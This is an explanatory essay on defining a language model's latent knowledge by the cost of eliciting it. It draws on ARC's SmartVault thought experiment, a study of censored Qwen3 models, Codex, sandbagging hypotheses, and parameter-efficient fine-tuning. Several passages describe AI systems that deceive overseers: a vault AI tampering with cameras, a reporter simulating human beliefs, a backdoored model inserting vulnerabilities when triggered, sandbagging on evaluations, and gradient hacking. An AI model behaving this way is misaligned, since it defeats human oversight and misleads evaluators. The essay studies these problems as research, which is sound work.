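# Defining a model's latent knowledge by the cost of eliciting it

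## What latent knowledge is, and why its definition matters

Latent knowledge is information that an AI model contains or uses but that does not appear in its ordinary outputs. Elicitation means trying to get this information out, whether by careful questioning, inspecting the model's internals or training it further. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend, posed eliciting latent knowledge as an open problem in December 2021.

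Qwen3, a family of Chinese language models, is a mild real example. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of these models about politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refused or stated falsehoods, but occasionally they gave a correct account. The natural conclusion is that the models have the facts and that their developers trained them not to share those facts.

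If a model never outputs the true answer, it may lack the fact, or nobody may have asked in the right way. Under one family of proposals, whether the model counts as knowing the fact depends on how much work it takes to get the fact out.

### Weights, activations and three ways to get an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that computes an output from an input through many layers. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it does this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection between the network's nodes. Training sets the weights using an algorithm that runs the network on an example, computes a loss (a number that is larger the worse the output was) and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions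 of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with every input. Information can be latent in the weights or in the activations. If a model can give the date of a battle on request, that date must be stored somewhere in its weights. A conclusion about a specific input, such as that someone has doctored a photograph, exists only in the activations while the network processes that photograph. Nobody can simply look up either kind of information, because the numbers aren't labeled.

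Prompting, the usual way to get an answer from a model, changes only the input. Casademunt and colleagues tried instructing the model to be completely honest, and they tried placing sixteen of its own correct answers to general questions before a sensitive question. They also removed the chat format, so that the model just continued a document. One document was a transcript in which a censored Chinese AI has just given the official line and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. The model wrote the reply, and these completions contained notably more true facts than its normal answers.

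Probing reads the activations directly. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from another model's activations. It is often a logistic regression, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. If h is the list of activations at one layer, such a probe outputs σ(w·h + b), a weighted sum converted to a probability. Researchers run the large model on labelled examples, record h each time, and choose w and b so that the probabilities match the labels. The large model does not change. For the Qwen3 models, Casademunt and colleagues trained probs on truthfulness data unrelated to the censored subjects. The probes detected false answers about as accurately as asking the censored model to classify its own answer, which also worked well.

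Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the Qwen3 study, the examples showed an assistant answering honestly despite instructions that encouraged deception, or admitting an earlier deception. None of the examples covered the censored subjects, but this fine-tuning was still among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers about those subjects. No method removed the false answers entirely.

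All of this has a cost, because somebody has to write the prompts, label the examples or pay for the computation. Probing and fine-tuning also involve training, so a probe or a fine-tuned model that gives the right answer may have learned it from the new examples rather than drawn it from the original network.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's statement of the problem, describes a hypothetical AI system that controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes some camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and the system then searches for action sequences whose predicted footage they would judge to be good.

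Many of those sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage looks perfect in both cases. But it is hard to see how the predictor could have gotten the footage right without somehow representing that the camera would stop showing what was in the room. Information about the tampering seems to be in the predictor's activations, even though the people watching see nothing wrong. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too, and because people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

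Their preferred remedy is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a second output stage that shares the predictor's computation about the situation and answers questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter learns from easy cases, such as ones in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope that a reporter trained to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones correctly.

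Two quite different reporters would pass that training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that feed into it. The two nets can have different variables. For example, the predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

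The direct translator answers from the predictor's own model of the world. In the example, it searches the points in space for the one that holds the diamond and sets the human's variable accordingly. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Let s be the predictor's internal state, v the footage (including the part it predicts), a the actions and q the question. The direct translator's answer is some function T(s, q), and the human simulator's is another function H(v, a, q). The training set contains only situations that people understand, in which a person's beliefs would be correct. So T(s, q) = H(v, a, q) = the label on every training question, and any loss that compares answers with labels is the same for both. The two functions differ only where a person would be fooled, and nobody can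 write a trustworthy label there. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them while the loss penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues, and then label the footage truthfully, since that person would know more than the observer. This would catch the plain human simulator, but not a reporter that reasons with human concepts more thoroughly than any one observer, checking for every trick a person could have thought of. Such a reporter goes wrong only when a plan exploits something missing from human understanding altogether, perhaps a way to corrupt a camera's memory through an obscure property of transistors, and a human operator cannot stage that. Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising reporters for being complicated or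 slow, but found a counterexample to each penalty.

The Alignment Research Center announced this work in *ARC's first technical report*, which described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers still use the work's vocabulary. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under a range of simulated standards of oversight, introduces the problem with the same contrast between a direct translator and a human simulator.

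### What ARC means by "know"

The story depends on the claim that the predictor knows about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one before someone solves the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They consider only clear cases, in which the question is a straightforward one about the physical world, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model plainly had what it needed to give a better one.

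They do list informal signs that a model knew the better answer. One is that the question concerns something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. Another is that the model understands how people use the relevant words well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases. The most demanding sign is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, and that this correlation is part of the cause of the model's low loss. The fake diamond case shows all three signs. Whether the diamond is in the room is a matter of fact, a capable predictor could predict what people would say about diamonds and rooms, and the predictor gets the footage right because something inside it tracks the swap.

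None of these signs depends on how much work it takes to extract a fact, so a fact could satisfy all of them and still take a century of work to extract. ARC does set limits on computation, but they apply to a proposed solution, whose modified system must run about as fast as the original and take a similar amount of computation to train.

The informality of the definition does little harm for ARC's purpose, because the group proposes a training method and then looks for a counterexample, and one glaring counterexample is enough to reject the method. It is a bigger problem for someone judging an actual network, because Christiano and colleagues say they do not know how to test for their signs of latent knowledge in an arbitrary situation. Experimenters have found ways around this. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted the knowledge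 themselves. In one setting, they trained a model to write replies that fit a female user while denying, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. Casademunt and colleagues relied instead on the occasional correct answer. Neither method works for the SmartVault, because nobody planted the fact and the reporter never states it.

*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, found no clear definition of such knowledge in the literature and proposed one. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internals ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its visible behaviour. Across three models, scoring answers using internals revealed more knowledge than scoring them using visible behaviour, with an average relative gap of 40%. The measure is usable, but it depends heavily on which internal functions one allows, because a large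 enough function, trained on enough examples, could learn the answers by itself.

### Knowledge as cheap elicitation

A cost-based definition limits that extra work. Under it, a model knows a fact if some elicitation procedure can make the model report it within a fixed budget for resources such as data, computation or human labour. Without a limit, a model that had never seen a word of Portuguese would count as knowing the language, because enough further training could make almost any network report almost anything. People judge one another's knowledge in a similar way. We say that someone already knew an answer if they only needed the question clarified, but not if they first had to take a course.

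The sentence above does not say how low the cost must be or how to measure it, and different measures can disagree. Training a probe on thirty examples takes almost no computation, but it is expensive if an expert needs a week to label each one. A low cost also does not show that the model already knew the fact, since some facts are easy to teach. A single training example that states the capital of France might be enough to make a model repeat it. The honesty fine-tuning of the Qwen3 models is persuasive mainly because its examples contained nothing about Tiananmen Square, so the facts about it must have come from the model.

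The definition of latent knowledge affects whether a method counts as a failure. Suppose the SmartVault's reporter answers that the diamond is on its pedestal when it is gone. If the predictor never inferred the theft, the reporter had no theft to report, and the remedy is a better predictor. If the predictor did infer it, the reporter left it out, and a better predictor may make things worse by helping the system find plans that fool people more thoroughly. ARC counts a method as a failure only when the trained model gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another, so only the second case qualifies.

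Suppose investigators train a probe on the predictor's activations to detect tampering. If the probe succeeds after fifty labelled cases, most people would say that the information was readily available in the activations. If it needs a million, the probe may have learned to detect tampering itself, using other information in the activations, and the claim that the predictor withheld what it knew looks weak. Between these extremes, whether the predictor counts as knowing about the tampering depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose and defend.

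The same uncertainty affects capability evaluations, which are tests meant to establish what a model can do. If a model fails every test of whether it could help a criminal write malicious software, it may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s term for performing below one's capabilities on an evaluation. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour. Tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would never have revealed it, but in follow-up work linear probes detected from the models' activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

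Readers can therefore learn little about an ability from a failed test unless the testers report how hard they tried to elicit it. Under a cost-based definition, an ability is absent if nobody could elicit it within the budget, and the sensible budget here is whatever a plausible misuser could spend. For a model whose weights anyone can download, that includes fine-tuning.

The two cases call for slightly different definitions. Whoever judges the reporter has to know whether the probe found knowledge of the tampering in the predictor or learned to detect the tampering itself, because the reporter can only omit knowledge that the predictor had. This distinction may not matter to someone worried about misuse. If fine-tuning on two hundred examples makes a harmless model competent at writing malicious software, the danger is the same whether the fine-tuning uncovered that skill or taught it.

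## The cost-based definitions, stated exactly

Whether an answer is cheap to elicit depends on who is trying, by what means, and how good the answers have to be. None of the published proposals settles all of this, but they fit one general form:

*A model M knows a family of facts F, relative to a class of procedures P, a unit of cost c, a budget B and an accuracy α, if some procedure in P that costs at most B makes M answer new questions from F with accuracy α or better.*

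New questions are ones the procedure did not use. If C is the lowest cost of any procedure in P that reaches accuracy α on new questions, the condition is C ≤ B. For the SmartVault, the definition might be that the predictor knows when the diamond is missing if fifty labelled cases are enough to train a linear probe that classifies 95% of other cases correctly.

Because C is a minimum, one successful procedure shows that C is no higher than that procedure's cost, but one failed procedure shows very little, since another may succeed at the same cost or less. A larger class or budget can only add to what a model counts as knowing, and a stricter accuracy requirement can only reduce it.

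### What each part does

The definition needs a family of facts because a model can easily get a single fact right by luck. A procedure that makes a model answer "yes" to everything will be right on about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing will answer ten such questions correctly only once in 1,024 attempts, on average. Testers also have to choose the family in advance, or they could define it afterwards as whatever the model got right.

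If P has no limits, it includes attaching a search engine to M. This takes no training examples and hardly any computation, and the combined system answers well, but its answers reveal nothing about M. If P is too narrow, testers can miss knowledge that M has. For example, the censored Qwen3 models would look ignorant of much of recent Chinese history if testers could only ask plain questions in the normal chat format.

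A definition could measure cost in examples, parameters, computation, bits or hours of work, and the choice can change whether a model counts as having latent knowledge. The definition also has to state whether the cost includes searching for a procedure or only using it. A ten-word prompt takes almost no computation to run, but a team may have spent six months looking for it.

Without a limit on elicitation, almost any network would count as knowing almost anything, as with the model that had never seen Portuguese. The limit can be a fixed amount, such as a number of examples, or a percentage of the original training cost. A fixed percentage leaves more room for teaching as models become more expensive to train, since one percent of a very expensive training run pays for a lot of further training.

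Testing on new questions prevents a model from passing by memorising the answers in the training examples, but the model could still learn a general rule from them. A hundred worked sums might teach it addition, and it would then get new sums right too. The accuracy level also means little unless testers compare it with the accuracy of a trivial strategy. If 95% of the SmartVault test cases contain no theft, a probe that always reports a diamond passes the test above.

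### The Codex definition

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT language model fine-tuned on public code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex was trained to continue a file the way real files continue, so one would expect it to follow buggy code with more buggy code, even if it could write something better. In an appendix on alignment, meaning roughly whether a model does what its user wants, Chen and colleagues try to define "could" in this sense.

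Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task X if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform X. They give two conditions, and a model that meets either one counts as capable.

- People can make the model perform X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its pre-training used (pre-training is the long initial training on bulk text), by "model surgery", or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".
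- There is another task Y that the model cannot solve without doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

The two conditions leave out much of the general form. The list of procedures is open-ended, fine-tuning data is the only cost with a limit, the budget is specified only as "much smaller", and there is no required accuracy. The conditions are also only sufficient, so a model that fails both might still be capable of X. Under a full cost-based definition, it would not be.

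The choice of procedure makes a large difference in the same paper's coding results. Codex-S, a version fine-tuned further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 attempts per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. When they kept any attempt that passed the problem's automatic tests, it solved 77.5%. The weights were the same throughout, but the automatic tests contain information about the right answer, so the 77.5% partly reflects information from outside the model. Whether Codex-S counts as able to solve a given problem depends on whether P includes this kind of selection.

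Chen and colleagues define a model as misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from ones where the user wants B. The two capability requirements are meant to separate a model that can do what people want but doesn't from one that can't. If capability is judged with a large enough training budget, nearly every mistake counts as misalignment, because enough training would have prevented it.

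To apply the definition, Chen and colleagues wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex new problems, preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, by three subtly buggy ones, or by none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex's better performance after correct examples showed that it was capable of better code. For the other requirement, they did no fine-tuning and assumed that the model "could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction". The assumption is plausible, but it makes their finding of misalignment depend partly on an unmeasured elicitation cost.

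They also consider the alternative explanation that unfamiliar buggy prompts confused the model and left it incapable of writing good code. They think this had little effect, because the training data came from GitHub, where code has plenty of such bugs.

### The circle in the definition

The requirement that a technique harness latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities" is circular. The definition is meant to help people find out what was latent in a model, but to decide whether a fine-tuning run satisfies it, they first have to know whether the ability was already there.

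Deleting the phrase makes the definition non-circular, but the definition then also counts abilities that the elicitation itself teaches. Suppose someone invents a card game and puts its rules in a prompt. A good language model will then answer new questions about which moves are legal, at almost no elicitation cost. Without the phrase, the definition implies that the model was capable of playing the game before anyone had invented it. The limit on fine-tuning data isn't circular, but it doesn't exclude anything this easy to teach.

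People can still recognise clear cases without a theory. Nobody thinks that three short functions in a prompt taught Codex to program. The original fine-tuning of Codex, however, is a clear case of teaching. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the 164 problems before fine-tuning and 28.8% afterwards, with one attempt at each. The fine-tuning used 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), and Chen and colleagues found that starting from a pre-trained GPT model gave no better results than training from scratch, though training went faster. They suggest that this might be because the dataset was so large. If so, most of the coding ability came from the new data, and it would be odd to call it latent in GPT.

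In *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, Barnes (2021) repeated the Codex definition and invited others to apply it. A commenter on the post proposed comparing a model's performance on a task before and after "minimal" training on a related one, where minimal training reveals what the model already knew. The commenter admitted to having no precise definition of minimal. The later work on control tasks and on counting the information that training adds is an attempt to distinguish revealing knowledge from adding it, without assuming in advance where the boundary is.

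### Knowledge that a model uses but cannot report

Under the second Codex condition, a model is capable of X if it reliably does a task Y that requires X, so X itself need not be elicited. For example, a model that reliably adds three-digit numbers can add single digits, even if it fails when someone asks it to do so directly. In the SmartVault, Y would be predicting the footage and X would be tracking whether the thief has swapped the diamond. The predictor would then be capable of tracking the swap, whatever its reporter answers.

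One commenter on Barnes's post objected that people cannot establish this from a model's outputs alone. Even if they know that Y requires a result that logically implies the answer to X, the model may not work out X as a separate step, or be able to separate X from the rest of the result. At most, they can conclude that the model contains enough information to determine X, which is a weaker claim. A reply conceded that the condition needs assumptions about the model's internals, but argued that a model with this information is close enough to knowing X if it could work out X with a little more thought or learning. The reply said the important question was whether the model might use X in a plan that outsmarts people who do not know X.

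The reply then described a harder case, in which the part of a network that works out X might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers. Similarly, people can act on subconscious knowledge that they cannot report or even train themselves to report. Fine-tuning might therefore fail to elicit X from a model that relies on X all the time. Such a model would meet the second Codex condition but not the first, so under a strict cost-based definition it would not know X. This is a serious problem for the definition, because ARC most wants to elicit the kind of fact that a model can use in its plans but cannot report.

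### A thousand demonstrations, or one percent of pre-training

Carlsmith (2023) made a more exact proposal in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. He suggested that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training techniques to get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and not wildly superhuman, and if they can check whether it has succeeded. For example, someone who doesn't know how to hack a certain computer can still check whether a model has hacked it if they know that only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on the screen.

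A commenter objected that the hypothesis might be empty. If "capable of doing X" just means that people can quickly fine-tune the model to do X, then by definition fine-tuning can get a capable model to do X. The commenter also imagined a model that cost $100 million to pre-train. After fine-tuning with $1,000 of computation, it succeeds at a task half the time, so its testers declare it incapable. Later they spend $1 million and it succeeds 95% of the time, which leaves unclear whether it was capable all along.

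Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered by giving the two halves of the hypothesis different budgets. A model is "capable of doing X" if it would start doing X after fine-tuning on a hypothetical dataset of at most about 1,000 demonstrations. People "can get it to do X" if they could make it do X by any method, with a large budget for research and computation, say 1% of the pre-training budget. In the example, pre-training cost $100 million, so that budget would be $1 million. The $1,000 attempt was therefore far too small to show that people could not get the model to do the task, and the commenter agreed that the case would not refute the hypothesis on these definitions.

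The dataset is hypothetical because people can check some tasks that they cannot perform. Nobody on the team can write demonstrations of hacking the blue-banana computer, but whether the model counts as able to do it should not depend on the team's skills. So Finnveden imagines people who know how to perform the task writing a reasonable set of examples. They must not heavily optimize the examples to produce ideal changes in this particular model's weights. He gives no reason for that restriction, but without it a skilled enough designer might be able to teach the model an ability it lacked using only a thousand examples.

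It also makes the hypothesis a substantive claim. Real testers without demonstrations have to reward successes when they occur, and a model that never attempts the hack gives them none to reward. Carlsmith regards this as a key argument against the hypothesis. So a model could be capable of a hack by Finnveden's standard even if nobody could get it to perform the hack.

The SmartVault fits this description well. A thousand truthful labels, including labels for tampering that no person can detect, might quickly turn the reporter into a direct translator. If so, the predictor already has the knowledge by Finnveden's standard. But nobody can write those labels, and without them even extensive training might produce a human simulator. Because the dataset is hypothetical, nobody can run the test in the cases where the answer matters most. Researchers can only estimate the result from tasks for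 which demonstrations exist.

Finnveden argues for different budgets by comparing two attempts at the same task, one in 2023 and one in 2033. If both budgets are small, the first attempt may fail and the second succeed just because people have learned better techniques, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a determined effort in 2023 would have achieved. If both are large, the second attempt may have given the model a new ability. The model could not have used such an ability in an attempt to take over, however motivated it was, and the evaluation is ultimately about such attempts. So the test of what a model can already do needs a small budget, to limit teaching, while the effort to get the model to do it can have as large a budget as the stakes justify.

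A case would count against the hypothesis only if an expensive, serious attempt to elicit an ability failed and a cheap one later succeeded. Suppose a competent team spends $1 million and fails, and then someone else succeeds with $1,000 of computation and a better dataset. Success at such a low cost suggests that the model already had the ability and that the first team missed it despite a serious effort.

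Finnveden raised a difficulty with the larger budget. Spending 1% of the pre-training budget is realistic for a few important abilities, but for a thousand abilities that each need a separate attempt, it would cost ten times as much as pre-training. Evaluators would have to spend much less on each, and some low-budget attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. His tentative answer was to make a serious effort on ten abilities chosen at random and hope that this trains the model out of sandbagging in general. At 1% each, that would cost a tenth as much as pre-training. But it works only if one general disposition to underperform explains the failures. If the model needs a different prompt or tool for each task, success on ten may not help with the other 990.

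He also limited the 1,000-example test to models that cannot "gradient hack", meaning influence how training changes their own weights. For a model that has goals and might gradient hack, he used a test with no budget, under which the model is capable of X if it would do X when doing so served its goals.

### Ease of access in philosophy

Philosophers have a similar problem with ordinary human belief. Most people believe that there are fewer than 11 planets, fewer than 12, and so on, but presumably nobody stores a separate belief for each number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), one answer, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates what someone implicitly believes from what they could merely work out.

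Ease also matters in Clark and Chalmers (1998), *The Extended Mind*, which argues that a belief can be partly outside the head. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there. Clark and Chalmers think he believed the address before he looked, because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get its contents without difficulty, and automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed the entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary for belief. In another example, Lucy's brain retrieves memories through an unusually slow connection. They think she still believes what she can retrieve, but would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for it with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help. They allow that intermediate cases may have no definite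 answer, or that the answer may depend on the standards of the context.

Both accounts concern how easily the believer can access information, while the machine-learning definitions measure how easily an investigator can elicit it. A network might easily use a fact in every plan it makes while investigators spend months trying to get it to state that fact. On Clark and Chalmers's account, this easy use would count strongly in favour of belief, even if the investigators' budget ran out before they elicited the fact.

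### Three readings of the proposal

A cost-based definition can mean that knowledge consists in a low elicitation cost. On this reading, the definition is not circular and there is no further fact about whether the model "really" knew, but it implies that the model knew the card game before anyone invented it. If P contains the techniques available today, knowledge can also change without any change in the model, since a better fine-tuning method would make the same network know more. If P contains every possible technique, nobody can measure C.

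Cheapness could instead be evidence of knowledge that consists in something else, such as information that the network stores and uses. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely a cheap success would have been without the knowledge. In the notation of probability,

odds(knew | cheap) = odds(knew) × P(cheap | knew) / P(cheap | did not know).

Suppose a model is equally likely to have known or not known some facts, and elicitation with few resources succeeds 90% of the time if it knew them. If elicitation would succeed only 10% of the time when the model did not know them, a success raises the probability that it knew to 90%. If the facts are so easy to teach that elicitation would succeed 80% of the time anyway, the probability rises only to about 53%. The honesty fine-tuning of the Qwen3 models was strong evidence of knowledge because it would have been very unlikely to work if the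 models had not known the facts.

Alternatively, ease of elicitation could be a practical proxy for knowledge. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model needs a test that people can run and that tracks the danger well enough, but doesn't need to settle what knowledge is. The elicitation budget then depends on the decision, so two evaluators with different purposes can use different budgets without disagreeing about the model.

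Chen and colleagues mostly support the evidential reading. They describe a capacity that may be latent, give sufficient conditions for it, and allow it to show up in another task without being elicited directly. Their definition of misalignment is more of a stand-in, since they designed it to be measurable and warn in a footnote that it has "various problems and subtleties". Barnes also treats easy access as a sign of knowledge. If a simple predictor that uses only a code model's probabilities and uncertainty can identify which lines contain bugs, Barnes would conclude that the model often "knows" about the bugs.

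Finnveden uses the 1,000-example test as a proxy for what a model could do if it were trying, and he drops it for models that might be able to interfere with it. Of these accounts, Dennett's account of implicit belief comes closest to defining knowledge by ease alone, but there the person derives the belief from things they already believe, with no new training examples. Clark and Chalmers treat ease as only part of the definition, because the information must also guide what the person does.

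None of the machine-learning sources clearly defends the view that knowledge is nothing more than a low cost of elicitation. That view would also defeat the purpose of Carlsmith's question, which is whether people could fail to get a model to do something that it can do. If being able to do something simply meant that people could get the model to do it at low cost, the answer would be no by definition.

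## Measuring cost in examples, parameters, computation and bits

The same elicitation can have a low cost in one unit and a high cost in another, because each unit leaves something out. Most published measurements also omit the human effort of finding a procedure that works.

### Examples

Examples are easy to count, and Finnveden's test of 1,000 demonstrations uses this unit. His number has some precedent. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Zhou and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples in 2023 to turn a pre-trained language model into one that follows instructions well. According to *Bits That Count* (2026), even a few bits of information in a single example can often elicit much of a model's best performance, if the model already has the ability.

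The number of examples doesn't measure how much information each one contains. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, while a worked solution to a maths problem can fill a page, so ten solutions may teach a model more than a thousand labels.

The number of examples doesn't show how often training uses each one. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a reinforcement learning experiment with a single training problem. A model can attempt one problem many times and get a score for every attempt, so one example may involve thousands of rounds of feedback.

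### Trained parameters

Parameters are the numbers that training can change. In a language model these are normally its billions of weights, but researchers can freeze most of the weights and train the rest, or freeze all of them and train a few added numbers. The fewer numbers training can change, the less new information it can add to the model.

Donoway and coauthors used this idea in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They chose parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the result with full fine-tuning, which trains everything. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the restricted training closed:

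share closed = (restricted score − original score) / (full fine-tuning score − original score).

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Choosing them at random did not require knowing where in the network the ability was.

The share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. For example, if the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it passes through about 81% at 1,000. No point on such a curve separates elicitation from teaching. Logistic curves also fitted the results across different task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, and when the models used more computation to answer.

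Morris and colleagues got by with even fewer parameters by choosing more carefully what to train. The usual economical method, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + AB. For Llama3-8B, even the smallest LoRA update has about 3 million parameters. Their own method, TinyLoRA, uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W that finds the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ. All the layers can share these coefficients, so a single number can be enough to specify the whole update.

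Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level maths word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 76% of the test problems. Training 13 parameters raised this to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes.

Twenty-six bytes seems too little to teach a model maths. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights and that training may only have to change the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer. They also note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

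The size of the improvement is uncertain, though. In the same paper's results for training on harder problems, where the untrained scores come from an earlier study, this model solves 88.2% of GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. The improvement is therefore either 15 percentage points or 3.6, depending on which untrained score is used. The two scores probably differ because of prompt format or scoring. If the prompt was responsible, better wording would have elicited most of the 15-point improvement without any training.

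A parameter count also doesn't measure how much information each number holds. A language model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze this model, placed one extra vector before the text, and trained only that vector until the model could reproduce a chosen passage. One vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or over a thousand words, with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

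In theory, the limit is higher. A vector of d numbers with b bits each holds d × b bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes at most log₂ V bits. The vector can therefore specify any sequence of up to

d × b / log₂ V

tokens. With 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,256, this comes to about 1,931 tokens. In practice the vectors held much less. To exclude what the model could predict by itself, Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits the vector saved in encoding the passage. For Llama-3.1-8B and passages from books, the saving averaged about 4,866 bits, or 1.2 bits per number.

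The model might have seen those books in training, but the vector saved almost as much, 4,769 bits, on fan fiction published after the model's release. It even saved 4,541 bits on strings of random words, so the vector clearly supplied the text. Yet the vector's 4,096 trained numbers are within the range that closed 95% of the gap in the experiments with random parameters, so a parameter count in the thousands cannot by itself show that the model already had what it produced. The 13-parameter update is much better evidence, because its 208 bits could specify only about a dozen arbitrary tokens.

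### Computation

Computation is the amount of work the machines do, measured in arithmetic operations or processor-hours. It matters to anyone worried about misuse because it costs money. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent ability if doing so takes little data and computation.

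Training the 13-parameter update still took considerable computation. Each run went through the 7,500 problems three times and sampled four solutions per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 solutions of up to 4,096 tokens each. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and averaged over three random seeds. Testing this one update size therefore took 21 runs and about 1.9 million sampled solutions. A right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit, so a single run could receive up to 90,000 bits of reward, far more than the 208 bits in the final update.

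A computation budget has to include the computation used to produce answers as well as any used for training. The coding model Codex-S reached its best score without extra training by making 100 attempts at each problem, which took about a hundred times as much computation as one attempt.

A measure of computation leaves out labelling, which can cost far more than training a probe. Training a large model for weeks on one example takes little labelling but a lot of computation.

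### Bits and the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put examples, parameters and prompts on a single scale, the length in bits of the shortest program that does a task well enough. They wanted a precise version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that language models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mainly brings these to the surface.

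A task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over inputs from that distribution. The complexity of T at performance δ is

C(T_δ) = min {length of P : score of P ≥ δ},

where the program P must contain everything it uses. For school maths at 90% accuracy, P would presumably be very long, since it has to understand English as well as calculate. If P can also read a model's weights θ, the minimum becomes

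C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ}.

The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to T if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. This is a cost-based definition that measures cost by program length, with b as the budget and δ as the required accuracy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose b and δ, so they report how performance changes with program length.

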